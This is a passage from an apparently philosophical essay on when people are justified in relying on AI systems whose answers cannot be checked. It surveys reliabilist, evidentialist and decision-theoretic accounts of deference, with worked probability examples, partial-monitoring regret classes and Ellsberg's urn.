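Durán judges the face classifier unreliable because it has only the first type of indicator. What counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network was not based on any theory of why people commit crimes. Its labels also don't reliably show who has committed a crime, since some offenders are never convicted and some innocent people are.

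This verdict doesn't fit easily with Durán's own definition. If the classifier were right about most faces, across an appropriate range of cases, it would be reliable whether or not it used any theory of crime. Durán might mean that the missing theory is evidence that the classifier would fail on other faces, which is a sensible prediction and consistent with reliabilism. But he also says that Wu and Zhang's belief would be unjustified however accurate the classifier was. In that case, the indicators are requirements that a system can meet or fail regardless of how often it is right. Durán declines to settle whether indicators confer reliability or are only a means to it. When correctness is hidden, it is more useful to treat the indicators as evidence of accuracy, because this keeps them connected to whether outputs are true. But then someone has to show that they do predict accuracy, which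 requires cases where people can observe both the indicators and whether the system is right.

The classifier is also an easy case, because everything except its score counts against it. It is harder to choose between a system that predicts recoveries very accurately but uses no medical theory and one that uses well-supported theory but predicts less well. Durán concedes that he has no complete answer to how people should weigh conflicting indicators, and says the weights depend on the context, people's values and goals, and the practices of the community that uses the algorithm. A defender could reply that scientists also manage without a general formula for weighing evidence, but scientists often find out when they have given something too much weight. If outcomes stay hidden, two hospitals could weigh the same indicators differently and reach opposite conclusions about a system, and neither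 would ever find out whether it was wrong.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, who named epistemic opacity, challenges reliabilism about algorithms by arguing that one error can be serious enough that people should stop calling a system reliable, even if the error barely changes its success rate. For example, a face-matching system might correctly identify thousands of suspects and then place one innocent person at a crime scene. Durán illustrates the same point with Ariane 5, a rocket that reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked on the earlier rocket and in testing, but on the Ariane 5 flight it tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

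Durán's response depends on what kind of error occurred. If it was random, such as a one-off fault in a calculation, it was bad luck and the system may still be reliable. To find out, he proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic, which means that something was wrong with the indicators:

- An indicator may be inadequate for new conditions. If a face-recognition system works well on uncovered faces and people start wearing masks, users should suspend judgement until the masks come off or someone adapts the system.
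- An indicator may be incorrect, like the face classifier's score. Users should replace it once a better one is available.
- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán would have doctors and researchers scrutinise critical outputs like this one, and sometimes let their judgement override the other indicators.

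Durán also argues that Humphreys comes close to demanding certainty, since every algorithm makes mistakes and some will be serious. For example, baricitinib's dangers for patients with weak immune systems didn't make BenevolentAI unreliable for everyone else.

Most of these rules tell people what to do after they notice a serious error, and Durán assumes that the relevant community can recognise one. An exploding rocket is an obvious error, but if a system recommended treatment A and the patient died years earlier than they would have on B, nobody would know there was an error to investigate. Running the system again would show whether it repeats the recommendation, but not whether the recommendation is wrong. The rule about changed conditions is more useful, because people can see that faces are masked without knowing which identifications are mistaken.

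### The user as part of the process

Computational reliabilism aims to justify human beliefs, but it usually attributes reliability to the computer. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that this leaves out how people interpret the output. Suppose a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

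The main example is a rescue robot that makes radiation maps for the police. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory radiation may also come from other sources. An officer who doesn't know this could read an accurate map and wrongly conclude that a room is safe.

A user can be much less reliable than the system they use. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A user who always accepts its answers is also right 90% of the time. A user who reverses 20 out of every 100 answers, chosen at random, is right on about 72 of the 80 accepted answers and 2 of the 20 reversed ones, or 74% in total. Durán now acknowledges that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people use it, but as Schmidt and Blatt point out, he doesn't develop the consequences.

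They also argue that the success rate a process needs to count as reliable should rise with the moral stakes. This gives Humphreys part of what he wanted, because the possibility of a disastrous error raises the standard, although one error does not automatically disqualify the system. The drawback is that two people with the same evidence could differ in what they are justified in believing because one has more to lose. Philosophers who think a belief can be justified only by considerations that bear on whether it is true reject this, and would say that the stakes affect only how someone should act.

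Most users can't assess these matters themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt recommend that independent certifiers examine both the system and its users' training. This could work well for the robot, because a certifier can hide radioactive sources in a room and see what officers conclude from the map. But no certifier can set up an equivalent test for a doctor choosing between A and B for one patient.

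### Which cases count?

The generality problem, a long-standing objection to reliabilism, is that the process behind any belief can be described in many ways, and these descriptions may differ in reliability. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the system was right on 60 overall but on only 12 of the 40 blurred ones. When it classifies another blurred scan, the process could be "this system reading a scan", which is 60% reliable, or "this system reading a blurred scan", which is 30% reliable. Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help, because a process that covers only the present scan is either 100% or 0% reliable, which turns reliabilism back into the outcome-based standard.

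The face classifier has the same problem. Suppose it did classify 95% of each group correctly, and the police used it on 10,000 people, 100 of whom were criminals. It would correctly flag 95 criminals and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals, even though it would classify 95% of all 10,000 correctly.

Durán's definition refers to "an appropriate range of cases" without explaining how to choose one. A similar question arises for some rival theories. According to safety theories, for example, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong, so safety theorists have to specify which other situations are similar enough to count. Baker-Hytch quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson conceding that the generality problem arises for his own safety theory.

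When people can check answers, a reasonable practical solution is to divide the cases by any feature that affects accuracy and use the narrowest group that still contains enough checked cases. Radiologists can learn that blur matters, for instance, because biopsies reveal more mistakes on blurred scans. Without biopsies or some other check, they might suspect that blur matters, but they couldn't measure how much, or tell whether the patient's age or the make of scanner matters more.

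The report about ten million documents belongs to at least two classes of cases. One is answers to questions about documents, and people may have checked hundreds of these and found the system right 95% of the time. The other is claims about archives too large for anyone to read, and nobody has checked any of these. A reliabilist can say that believing the report is justified if the system is reliable across the right class. But users have no agreed way to decide which class that is, and if it is the second, they can't measure the system's reliability.

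## The evidentialist view: deferring as far as one's own evidence supports

People who can't measure a system's reliability usually know something about it, such as who built it, what data it receives and what specialists think of it. Evidentialists hold that the right response to advice depends on evidence like this. In the standard statement of the theory, from 1985, the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that an attitude towards a claim (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) is justified for a person if and only if it fits the evidence that person has at the time. Many evidentialists also include degrees of confidence among these attitudes.

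Someone who takes advice has evidence about the advisor as well as evidence about the question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, even without checking any of the cars. The blindfold is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. It is an undercutting defeater because it shows that the descriptions are poor evidence, whereas a rebutting defeater would show that a description was false.

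Evidentialism applies even when no one can observe whether a system is correct, because some level of confidence in treatment A fits whatever evidence a doctor has about the system recommending it. Two doctors with different evidence may be right to respond differently. A common objection is that the view rewards ignorance, since a doctor who never looked into a system's known faults has no evidence of them. Evidentialists usually reply that the doctor's belief fits the evidence, but that the doctor was negligent in not gathering more.

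### Five sources of evidence about an advisor

Goldman, who also developed process reliabilism, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge the question directly and has only what Goldman calls "his own justificational resources." Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

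Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. A novice can judge an expert's record because an answer that only experts can work out today may be obvious to everyone later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Novices can also see that treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. That comparison works for groups of patients but not for the choice between A and B for one patient. The system that reports a pattern in ten million documents has no record on such claims.

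Credentials lose much of their value too. Goldman argues that experts with proven records can train and vouch for others, so a few records can support trust in many people. If nobody in the chain has a record on the kind of question at issue, a credential shows only that the certifier approved of the candidate's methods and beliefs. The same goes for an auditor's approval of an AI system.

Agreement among experts can still be evidence when a novice can't check the answers, but only if the novice knows something about how the experts reached their views. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's thousand followers therefore add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Even someone who copies the guru only 80% of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely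 to copy him when he is wrong, and Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A novice may be able to rule out this kind of copying by learning that two scientists ran separate experiments. AI systems trained on similar data are harder to treat as independent.

People can find evidence that an advisor's interests may affect its advice without knowing whether the advice is correct. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Readers can see this gap without knowing which drugs were worth using, although some of it may exist because companies and non-profits chose different drugs to study. Such evidence is a better reason to distrust a biased advisor than to trust an unbiased one, who may still be incompetent.

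Novices can also use experts' arguments as evidence. A novice who can follow an argument can assess its conclusion directly. One who can't may still notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted in return, which Goldman treats as a sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot writes fluently whether or not it is right, so its users should give fluency almost no weight.

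### Should the user's own reasons still count?

Suppose a doctor's evidence supports trusting the system's judgement over the doctor's own. The doctor leans towards treatment B for several reasons, but the system recommends A. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds a view known as preemption, on which the fact that an authority believes something replaces a layperson's own reasons on the matter. On this view, the doctor still has the reasons for B but should stop using them.

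Zagzebski's main argument, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a doctor is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree on 34 of every 100 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. The doctor gets 90 right by always following the system, but only 80 if the doctor also weighs personal reasons and so overrules the system in a random half of the disagreements.

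This argument assumes that the doctor can't tell when to overrule the system. A doctor who overruled it only on the seven questions where it was wrong would get 97 right. Overruling helps whenever the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule. When outcomes stay hidden, doctors can't learn from experience whether they meet that standard.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, surveys the objections to preemption, including Jennifer Lackey's argument that it is never the right response to an authority. People who grow up among extremists may sincerely regard extremist leaders as authorities, and if the leaders' word replaced their own reasons, they would have no grounds for rejecting it. Jäger replies that this problem doesn't arise if an authority must actually be better informed, since the leaders are not. But this doesn't help the followers, who can't tell whether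 their leaders are better informed. People who rely on advice that nobody can check have a milder version of the same problem.

Jäger accepts that preemption can be appropriate when a layperson knows nothing about a subject and the authority is known to be very reliable. Otherwise, the layperson may have good reasons the authority has missed. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered his reasons. Jäger adds that people need to keep weighing reasons if they want to understand a subject and not just hold correct beliefs about it.

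Dormandy (2017), in an article also called *Epistemic Authority*, treats a person's own reasons differently depending on whether they support or oppose the authority's view. If a botanist identifies a flower as a Bavarian gentian and a hiker's own reading supports this, the hiker should rely on both. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the reading still supports the belief. But if the hiker's reading suggests another flower, Dormandy thinks it loses all its force, because a real authority has probably considered such evidence and rejected it.

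Constantin and Grundmann, in a short paper with the same main title, defend preemption without relying on track records. They argue that an authority's belief is an undercutting defeater for the layperson's own reasoning, because it probably results from a better evaluation of the same evidence. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, compares this with learning that a red light is shining on some objects. However vividly red they look, their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour. Likewise, laypeople who add their own evidence to an expert's verdict will move away from that verdict, probably by double-counting or misjudging evidence the expert has already weighed.

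Grundmann's version of preemption doesn't apply if laypeople have reason to think that they hold evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. The last exception covers many contested legal and medical cases. The exception for unshared evidence brings Grundmann close to Jäger, because both would let Bocheński use information his instructor lacked. They differ mainly on how safely a layperson can assume that an expert has already considered everything.

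### When the user's opinion adds information

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a doctor starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be better for a patient. The doctor has reason to think that the system picks the better treatment 80% of the time, and that the doctor's own judgement does so 70% of the time. When the system recommends A, the odds that A is better are 4 to 1. The doctor's own opinion then changes the odds as follows:

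Pr(A better | *s*, *d*) / Pr(B better | *s*, *d*) = 4 × Pr(*d* | A better, *s*) / Pr(*d* | B better, *s*)

Here *s* is the system's recommendation of A and *d* is the doctor's opinion. The last fraction measures how much the opinion adds once the doctor knows the recommendation. Goldman applies the same test to a second expert.

If the doctor and the system err independently, an opinion in favour of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, raising them to about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of 90%. An opinion in favour of B multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, lowering the probability to 63%. The doctor should choose A either way, as preemption recommends, but shouldn't be equally confident in both cases. The difference could matter if A has worse side effects or if there is time for another test.

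Now suppose the system has already read the doctor's notes and made full use of them. Over 600 patients, it is right about 480 and wrong about 120. The doctor agrees with it in five-sixths of each group, which is 400 of the 480 and 100 of the 120. The doctor is still right 70% of the time, but the fraction in the formula is now 1. The system is right in 400 of the 500 cases where they agree and in 80 of the 100 where they disagree, so the probability that it is right stays at 80% whether or not the doctor agrees. Constantin and Grundmann have this situation in mind.

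The example also raises a problem for Dormandy's view. The 80% figure averages cases where the doctor agrees and cases where the doctor disagrees, so if agreement raises the probability above 80%, disagreement must lower it. An opinion that could have gone either way therefore can't add support when it agrees with the authority and have no effect when it disagrees.

New evidence can even reverse the decision. If the doctor learns a fact the system lacked, and that fact is nine times as likely to be true if B is better than if A is, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. In this example, the doctor should overrule the system whenever the new evidence favours B by more than 4:1.

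Without an answer key, a doctor can't measure these probabilities directly or infer them from agreement rates alone. The doctor and the system agree 62% of the time in the independent case and 83% when the system has already used the notes, but two independent judges who were each right about 91% of the time would also agree about 83% of the time. However, the doctor can find out what information the system received and remove a detail to see whether the recommendation changes. This may show whether the system used the detail, but not whether it gave the detail the right weight.

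### Can an AI system be an authority?

Philosophers developed these views for human experts. Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) is one of the main attempts to extend them to AI. Some definitions of authority require beliefs and an ability to communicate reasons, which AI systems may lack. Hauswald favours a functional definition, on which an authority is whoever or whatever is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) builds on this work and argues that some AI systems could qualify as authorities, although few current ones easily meet the requirements.

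Others disagree. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) argues that large language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they say. An evidentialist doesn't have to settle either question, because a thermometer's readings are evidence even though it can't take responsibility for them. Accountability still matters indirectly, since a human expert who could lose a licence has a reason to be careful.

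Lange rejects preemption for AI, arguing that the usual objections to it become stronger. A system's statistical success may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. And if it returns only a verdict, users who give up their own reasons get none in return. The last point fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which will give reasons if asked, though they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

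Lange instead defends a total evidence view, on which users weigh the system's output together with their own reasons. They should withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- **Signs of bias or error:** evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
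- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. This default makes Lange's rule closer to Grundmann's than its name suggests. In the independent case above, a doctor who leans towards B has grounds for being less confident in A, even if none of the four conditions applies. A strict total evidence view would take the doctor's opinion into account, but Lange's rule recommends deferring.

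### Lange's conditions when nobody can check the answers

Novel evidence is the easiest condition to apply without knowing the correct answers, because users can often find out what information a system was given. Lange suggests that they could also give it the missing information and ask again. This works if the system evaluates the information properly. If it tends to agree with its users, a doctor who mentions a preference for B may be recommended B. The system is then a non-discriminating reflector of the doctor, so its agreement is no additional evidence for B.

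Signs of bias can also appear when no one can check the answers. For instance, a system might change its recommendation when only the patient's name changes. But recurring errors may go undetected, so a record with no known errors is only weak evidence of reliability.

Users can easily see that two authorities disagree, but they may have no records to show whether the two are comparably reliable, as Lange's condition requires. If any qualified dissenter counts, users will often have to withhold deference, given how often the physicians in the HealthBench study disagreed. If only dissenters with an equally good record count, the condition may never apply to a system that outperforms every human on checkable questions.

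The most serious problem is domain mismatch, where a system's record covers different kinds of questions from the one at hand. Lange ties authority to demonstrated reliability, which requires sustained accuracy in the system's domain. If developers can validate a system only by comparing its answers with correct ones, its validated domain seems to contain only checkable questions. Users would then have to avoid deferring to it on any question that nobody can check, however accurate it has been on others.

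A defender of Lange could reply that a domain can include questions nobody has checked. The laboratory that tested a random sample of readings validated its system for the untested ones too. This reply works for many cases where one answer stays hidden, but not for the report on ten million documents, because there is no such sample.

The defender could also narrow the claim to one about groups. Trials can validate predictions about groups, so the doctor can defer on the claim that patients like this one do better on A, which is often enough to justify prescribing it.

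Neither reply helps with the archive, but withholding deference doesn't mean ignoring the advice. On Lange's definition, an output is a reason to weigh with others, so someone undecided about the pattern might read the report and move to 60% confidence without adopting its conclusion. This seems the best reply, and it fits evidentialism well. But domain mismatch then no longer settles what the user should do, because Lange's conditions don't determine whether the evidence supports 60% confidence, 90%, or hardly any change. That depends largely on whether a system's success on questions people can check is evidence about its answers to questions they can't.

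## The decision-theoretic view: deferring when it is the better bet

A doctor has to choose a treatment even if the evidence leaves her unsure how far to trust an AI system. She can use decision theory to choose with whatever probabilities she has. On this view, relying on the system is a policy, and a person should adopt it if, by their own probabilities, it has a higher expected value than the alternatives. The policy can be right even when an answer turns out wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the basic reason for judging reliance this way, which is that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for how little the decision-maker knows at the time. Guo and colleagues took the probabilities for their rational benchmark from experiments with an answer key, but a user without an answer key has to supply her own.

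### When deferring has the higher expected value

Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. She thinks an AI system is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 50% accurate, so its expected accuracy is (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 70%. If all mistakes are equally bad, she should defer, because 70% is higher than her own 60%. She should do so even though she thinks there is an even chance that the AI is less accurate than she is, because she would expect to gain 30 correct answers per 100 if it is better and lose only 10 if it is worse.

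When mistakes differ in cost, the rule becomes:

Defer if (1 − *a*) × *k* < (1 − *h*) × *m*, or equivalently if *a* > 1 − (1 − *h*) × *m*/*k*

Here *a* is the AI's expected accuracy, *h* is the user's accuracy, and *k* and *m* are the average harm from a mistake by the AI and by the user. If *k* and *m* are equal, deferring is the better bet whenever the AI is expected to be more accurate than the user.

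Now suppose the user is judging whether patients have a serious disease, and half of them do. She is cautious, so of her 40 mistakes per 100 patients, 35 are false alarms and 5 are missed cases. She expects the AI's 30 mistakes to divide evenly between the two. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 5, her mistakes do 35 + 25 = 60 units of harm and the AI's do 15 + 75 = 90. An AI mistake then does 3 units of harm on average and one of hers does 1.5, which raises the threshold for deferring from 60% accuracy to 80%. She expects the AI to be right only 70% of the time, so she should decide alone. Deferring would be the better bet only if a missed case were less than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

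The expected accuracy has to be an average over the questions the user will ask, which may be harder than the ones in a benchmark. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. A person who needs spans under 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average looks safe.

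In Gans's full model, the system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If λ is the density of those points, a user's expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice the expected error in a gap of average length. A user who can't tell which questions fall in the gaps should adopt the system only if the stakes are low enough to tolerate an average error of that size. A user who can tell always gets some value, by using the system only where the error is small enough. Users usually learn where the gaps are from mistakes they can see, so when outcomes are hidden, they will probably have to decide based on the average error alone.

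### Adopting an expert's probability and letting the expert decide

A user who follows a recommendation still has to decide how confident to be in it. The simplest principle of deference is to match the expert:

Pr(claim | the expert's probability for the claim is *q*) = *q*

If a doctor treats a system as an expert in this sense and learns that it assigns an 80% probability to A being better, she becomes 80% confident that A is better. Philosophers call this principle Reflection, and in its full form it applies to all the expert's opinions at once.

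*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that Reflection fails for an expert who is unsure whether its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Anyone who supposes that a particular set of opinions is the expert's is certain of this under that supposition. The expert isn't certain, so the person's opinions can't match the expert's in the way Reflection requires. A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning which opinions are the expert's, but this is too weak. Someone could satisfy the repaired principle while knowing that the expert always gives 80% probability to the false one of two possibilities and so would lose every bet.

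Their own account starts from decisions. A person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, they would rather let the expert's probabilities settle it than choose by their own. Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and threshold *t*

Total trust means that learning that the expert's estimate is at least *t* brings the person's own estimate to at least *t*. The theorem assumes a finite number of possibilities, an expert with one precise set of probabilities in each, and an expert who chooses whatever maximises the person's expected payoff. It also covers every decision that could depend on those possibilities, and few people would trust an AI system that far. Dorst and colleagues prove that being willing to let the expert decide on a single topic requires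 total trust on that topic, but they leave open whether total trust is always enough.

A listener can have total trust in an expert without adopting the expert's exact probabilities. An online companion essay, *local trust*, describes a forecaster, Alice, whose probability for rain is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. A listener who starts at 40% would move only to 70% on hearing Alice say 75%. But if the listener learned only that Alice was at least 75% confident, the listener would move to 75%, because rain is even more likely on the days when she is certain. The listener should therefore let Alice accept or refuse any bet on rain rather than bet without her. Hearing her forecast first and then betting on the listener's own revised probability would be better still.

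These results assume that the expert wants what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and applies the theory to AI. It shows that handing over every decision requires near-perfect agreement in values, while handing over one kind of decision may not. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and someone who always opens it gets 2 on average. If an agent with the same values decides for them after learning one number that isn't in the box, their average rises to 2.33. If the agent also privately gains 4 or loses 3 from opening the box, with equal probability, the person's average falls to 1.92, so the agent's better information no longer makes up for the difference in values.

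### Free advice

Even a user who doubts an AI system can ask for its answer and then decide. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 supports doing so. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Hosiasson had reached similar results earlier. The theorem compares choosing an act now with making a free observation first:

Σₑ Pr(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Pr(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

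Here *e* is a possible result of the observation, *a* is an act, and EU is expected utility. On the left, the person picks the best act for each result, while on the right they pick one act for all results. Being able to vary the act with the result can't lower expected utility, and raises it unless one act is best for every result.

Suppose a doctor is 60% confident that treatment A is better than treatment B. She thinks the AI system is 70% accurate whichever treatment is better, and that its accuracy doesn't depend on her own reasons. If it recommends B, the probability that B is better rises to 61%, so she switches. She expects to be right 70% of the time if she asks the system and 60% if she doesn't. If she thought the system was only 55% accurate, she would still favor A after it recommended B, so asking would gain her nothing.

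The theorem assumes that the observation is free, that its possible results are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and that the person has coherent probabilities, updates them correctly and then maximises expected utility. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accordingly defines an AI signal's value as the reduction in expected loss if someone used it optimally, and notes that people may give it too much or too little weight. The theorem also assumes that looking changes nothing else. If consulting the system made the doctor less careful with her own examination, free advice could still do harm. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may be false as general advice, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of making one's act depend on the answer to a question.

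Good's theorem also concerns what the doctor expects by her own probabilities. If the system is actually right only 40% of the time, she still has good reason to consult and follow it, and she gets 40 answers in 100 right when she could have got 60.

### What hidden outcomes change

If outcomes were visible, that mistake wouldn't last long. The user in the earlier example thinks the AI is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate. If she could find out which, she would defer to the better system and overrule the worse one, and her expected accuracy would rise from 70% to (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 75%. If she checked ten answers and nine were right, the probability that she had the 90% system would rise to about 98%. If five were right, it would fall below 1%.

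If nobody can check the answers, using the system gives her no such evidence. After 10,000 questions, she may still think the two accuracies are equally likely. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, and in their simulations a standard learning algorithm moves towards the best policy. But the simulations give the algorithm the payoff of every choice it makes, which she would not have.

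The theory of partial monitoring makes this difference exact. It studies repeated decisions in which the learner doesn't directly observe its losses, only feedback that may or may not be informative. The learner knows in advance what loss and feedback each action would produce under each possible outcome. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the loss from the best single action in hindsight. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a proof that every finite problem of this kind falls into one of four classes, according to how the worst-case regret of the best possible learner grows with the number of rounds, *n*.

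One example is a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know" for each email. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1. Answering "don't know" incurs a loss of *c*, but it is the only answer that reveals whether the email was spam.

| Class | Growth of regret | Rough size after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivial** | None | 0 | *c* = 0 |
| **Easy** | √*n*, up to logarithmic factors | 100 | *c* is above 0 and at most ½ |
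| **Hard** | *n*^(2/3) | 460 | *c* is above ½ |
| **Hopeless** | *n* | A fixed share of 10,000 | No "don't know" option |

Regret per round is zero or shrinks towards zero in the first three classes, but no learner can achieve this in a hopeless problem.

A user who can only defer or decide alone, and never learns who was right, can't learn from experience which is better. Suppose she is 60% accurate alone and defers on a share *f* of questions. If the AI is 90% accurate, always deferring would have been best, and she loses 30 × (1 − *f*) correct answers per 100. If it is 50% accurate, always deciding alone would have been best, and she loses 10 × *f*. Since she observes the same things either way, she can't choose a different *f* for each case. The larger of the two losses is smallest when she defers on three-quarters of the questions, and she then loses 7.5 correct answers per 100 in both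 cases. This rate never falls with experience, so over 10,000 questions she loses 750.

A definitive test, even an expensive one, would serve the same purpose as "don't know" and move her into a better class. Anything that revealed how the two policies compare would also do this, because a learner only needs to estimate differences in loss, as Lattimore and Szepesvári show. The bail and treatment trials described earlier reveal such differences, but the report on ten million documents allows neither a test nor a comparison.

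A user can still choose rationally in a hopeless problem. By her own probabilities, her expected regret is 5 correct answers per 100 if she always defers and 15 if she always decides alone, so she should defer if she wants the highest expected value. But if her probabilities are wrong, nothing she observes later will correct them.

### Does the verdict only repeat the prior?

The main objection is that the calculation seems to turn a user's first guess about the AI into a decision without improving the guess. Suppose a second user has the same accuracy and the same evidence, but gives the AI only a 20% chance of being the 90% system. This user expects it to be 58% accurate and decides alone. Both users have calculated correctly, and neither will ever find out who was wrong. Such guesses matter a lot in practice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found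 that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy handed it more decisions, and that people revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

The guess doesn't have to be precise, though. If the costs are equal, deferring is the better bet whenever the chance of having the 90% system is above 25%, so a user who puts that chance at 40% and one who puts it at 80% should both defer.

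Some guesses are also incoherent, and a user can discover this without knowing the correct answers. If a doctor believes that a system picks the better treatment 80% of the time, whichever treatment that is, she should expect it to recommend A for between 20% and 80% of patients. If it recommends A for 95 out of 100, her belief is almost certainly false. Dorst and colleagues also prove that a person who totally trusts an expert must hold probabilities that are an average of those the expert might have. A doctor who is sure the system will give A at least a 60% chance of being better, but who gives it 40% herself, doesn't totally trust the system. These checks rule out some priors, but the two users who disagreed about deferring would both pass.

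Indirect evidence can help the first user distinguish the two systems. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she should agree with the 90% system on 58% of questions and with the 50% system on 50%. A thousand questions would usually be enough to detect this difference. But the inference depends heavily on the errors being independent. She would also agree with the 50% system on 58% of questions if they were both right on 34% of them, instead of the 30% expected under independence.

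Research on choosing between tests reaches the same conclusion more generally. *Sequential Learning without Feedback* (2016) considers a series of tests, such as those in airport security, where nobody learns the true answers. Without further assumptions, no learner can keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds. One assumption that helps, strong dominance, is that whenever a cheaper test is right, the later ones are right too. Every disagreement is then a mistake by the cheaper test. If a user is right 60% of the time and disagrees with an AI on 30 questions in 100, strong dominance implies that the AI is right on 90. Without it, the AI could be right on anywhere from 30 to 90. *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (2019) gives a method whose regret under strong dominance grows no faster than in an easy problem. Under a weaker version that allows some exceptions,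 its regret grows no faster than in a hard problem, up to logarithmic factors. The 2016 paper found that the weaker version appeared to hold in several real datasets. A user with no answer key can't check whether it holds for her own questions, so she needs a prior about how the AI's errors relate to hers instead of a prior about its accuracy.

The best reply to the objection is that deciding alone also depends on a prior. The example assumed the user was 60% accurate, but if nobody can check the AI's answers to these questions, nobody can check hers either. Perhaps she is equally likely to be 75% or 45% accurate. Her expected accuracy is still 60%, and refusing to defer is a bet on that figure. Her familiarity with her own reasoning doesn't measure how often she is right, though it may make refusing seem the safer bet.

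This reply removes the presumption in favour of deciding alone, but it doesn't show that anyone should defer. The objection is right that calculating expected value adds no support to a poorly supported prior. A user who has no idea whether the chance that she has the 90% system is above or below one in four can't apply the rule, and she may doubt that any single probability describes what she believes.

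## Relying on AI when its accuracy is ambiguous

Ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, is uncertainty that no single probability captures. It differs from risk, in which people know the odds but not the outcome.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both choices favour the bet with known odds, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

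No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, because yellow wins either way. So people who make both choices are not maximising expected value, whatever their prior.

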